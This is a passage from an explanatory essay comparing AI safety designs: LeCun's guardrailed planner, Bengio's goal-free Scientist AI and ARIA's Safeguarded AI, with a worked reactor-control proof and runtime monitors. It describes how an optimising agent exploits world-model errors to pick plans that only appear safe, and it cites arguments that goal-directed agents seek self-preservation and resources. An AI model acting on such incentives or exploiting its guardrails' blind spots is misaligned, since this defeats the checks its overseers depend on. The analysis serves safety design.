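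However, the guardrails must be strict limits, not just extra penalties. If the penalty for hitting a person is 40 and the reward for finishing the task quickly is 50, the system will hit the person to finish quickly. Strict limits avoid this, but sometimes no plan satisfies all of them, and the designers have to decide what the system should do in that case.

Strict limits also apply only to the states that the world model predicts. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from people, and its fastest plans would all bring it within 0.8 metres of someone. The world model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, so the chance that it overestimates a given plan's distance by 0.2 metres or more is about 3 in 100,000. If the planner considers 1,000 such plans, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly appears safe is about 3 per cent. If it considers 100,000,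 the chance is about 96 per cent. The planner selects the fastest plan that appears safe, so it will choose one of these unsafe plans whenever it finds one. Improving the planner so that it considers more plans can therefore make the robot less safe unless the world model improves too.

The guardrails could also be wrong. A rule that a robot must keep its distance from people is easy to write, but it does not prevent the robot from locking someone in a room. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun's proposal leaves the main technical problem unsolved, because nobody knows which fixed objectives would make a powerful agent reliably kind or obedient. Even a good rule depends on a learned world model. If further training changes how that model represents people, the guardrail will protect something else, even though its formula stays the same.

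In LeCun's argument, the mathematics guarantees only that an ideal planner chooses plans that it predicts will satisfy the guardrails. He has to assume that the predictions are accurate and that the guardrails cover the harms that matter. Engineers could test the first assumption by comparing predicted states with real ones. They should do this for the plans that the planner selects, because a model that is accurate on average may be wrong about those plans. They could test the second by having people search for harmful plans that satisfy every guardrail. They would have to repeat both tests whenever the world model changes.

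### Goals within limits, or no goals

Bengio and LeCun argued on opposite sides of a 2023 public debate about whether AI poses an existential threat, and their designs reflect that disagreement. LeCun's system is a goal-directed agent, which Bengio wants to avoid. Bengio and colleagues cite arguments that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and gain resources. They also say that defining harm well enough to withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". LeCun's guardrails have to withstand that pressure, because the planner always looks for the plan that scores best among those they allow.

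The obvious weakness of Bengio's design is that a predictor with no goals can't drive a car or run a factory. Bengio acknowledged to Wiblin that people want agents and are building them.

The two designs become more similar when the Scientist AI acts as a guardrail for an agent. Like LeCun's design, the combined system searches for actions, predicts their consequences and rejects those that cross a fixed limit. The search therefore puts the same pressure on its definition of harm as on LeCun's guardrails. The main remaining difference is that Bengio's predictor is supposed to estimate harm without being influenced by which actions its estimates would allow. That would be a real advantage if training can achieve it, because an agent could then benefit from the predictor's accidental errors but not from its cooperation.

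### Safeguarded AI and what ARIA changed

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme makes no assumption about what an AI wants. It relies on three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings behave, including what people don't know about them.
- A specification states which behaviour is acceptable. It might, for example, limit how much the system may raise the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.
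- A verifier checks a proof, or some other certificate, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

An untrusted AI can search for the certificate, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal. The original plan was to demonstrate such "gatekeepers" in important industries to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through them.

In May 2026, the programme's director set out a revised plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. Frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning its own machine-learning systems to tools that let AI agents produce verified software and designs. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

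Neither reason is an objection to proofs of safety. But the new aim is much more modest, because a verified power-grid controller makes the grid safer without constraining AI systems elsewhere. Ammann also says that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and that ARIA is monitoring whether it should assume frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

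### A controller that never leaves its safe region

The engineer at the chemical plant can use the method on a small problem. Let xₜ be the difference in degrees between a reactor's temperature and its target at minute t. The specification says that the reactor is safe while xₜ is between −10 and 10. In her world model,

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ + wₜ,

where uₜ is the heating or cooling that the controller applies and wₜ is a disturbance, such as a change in the incoming gas. Without control, any deviation grows by 20 per cent a minute. She chooses uₜ = −0.7xₜ, which gives

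xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + wₜ.

Suppose that no disturbance is larger than 5 degrees in either direction. If the reactor is in the safe region now, then a minute later

|xₜ₊₁| ≤ 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10,

so it is still in the safe region. The same step applies to every later minute, so a reactor that starts in the region never leaves it. This is a complete proof, and it covers infinitely many sequences of disturbances that no series of tests could cover.

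Now suppose the real disturbance is 6 degrees every minute. Starting from its target, the reactor deviates by 6 degrees after one minute, 9 after two and 10.5 after three, which is outside the safe region. The proof contains no mistake, but one of its premises is false, so it no longer guarantees that the reactor stays safe. A larger disturbance doesn't always cause a failure, however, since a single one of 6 degrees is harmless if the reactor is at its target.

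Other premises can fail in the same way. If deviations really grow by 30 per cent a minute, the reactor follows xₜ₊₁ = 0.6xₜ + wₜ, and a permitted disturbance can raise the deviation from 10 to 11. The deviation can also reach 11 if the cooling system can remove only 6 degrees a minute, because the controller has to remove 7 when the deviation is 10.

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| Deviations grow by 20 per cent a minute | Measured, with some error |
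| The heating and cooling deliver what the controller asks for | Measured when new, then assumed |
| No disturbance exceeds 5 degrees | Measured so far, assumed for the future |
| Staying within 10 degrees prevents an explosion | Assumed, or supported by chemistry |
| If the model is right, the reactor stays within 10 degrees | Proved |

The bound on disturbances is the hardest premise to test. Suppose the engineer records 10,000 minutes without seeing a disturbance above 5 degrees. As with 10,000 clean tests of an AI model, she can't rule out a rate of about 3 in 10,000, even if the minutes are independent. A year has 525,600 minutes, so there could be about 158 of these disturbances a year. To do better, she needs a physical reason for the bound, such as a valve that can't let in more than a certain amount of gas, and she has to test the valve.

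### Proofs about models and physical systems

Critics have long argued that engineers can't prove anything about a physical machine. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is a mathematical object, but that we can learn only from experience how a computer running it will behave. Many computer scientists were angry, partly because they had never claimed otherwise. Fetzer was right about the distinction, but proofs are still useful. The engineer learns from her proof which four things to worry about, and she doesn't need to test every sequence of disturbances.

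Experience with verified software supports both sides. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three distributed systems that contained formally verified components. The bugs came from false assumptions about the parts that the proofs relied on, such as unverified code and the specifications. But Ammann reports that verified components in a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. She adds that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, which she hopes AI will change.

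Physical systems with many people in them are harder still. The engineer's reactor has one variable, whereas an AI managing a hospital would need a world model covering patients, staff and equipment. Ammann accepts that as AI does more of the proving, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. Safeguarded AI therefore needs tests, for each application, of whether the world model predicts new observations, whether experts can find harmful behaviour the specification permits, and whether the deployed system is the one the proof describes.

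Some of this testing can continue while the system runs. ARIA wants monitors that check whether observations still fit the world model, and a backup controller to take over if they don't. Suppose disturbances in the reactor normally stay below 3 degrees. The temperature then stays within 6 degrees of its target, because 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6. If a monitor triggers a shutdown at the first disturbance above 3 degrees, that disturbance would have to exceed 7 degrees to take the reactor out of the safe region, since 0.5 × 6 + 7 = 10. The engineer can then tolerate some errors in her bound, provided she has also tested that the monitor detects them and that the shutdown works within a minute.
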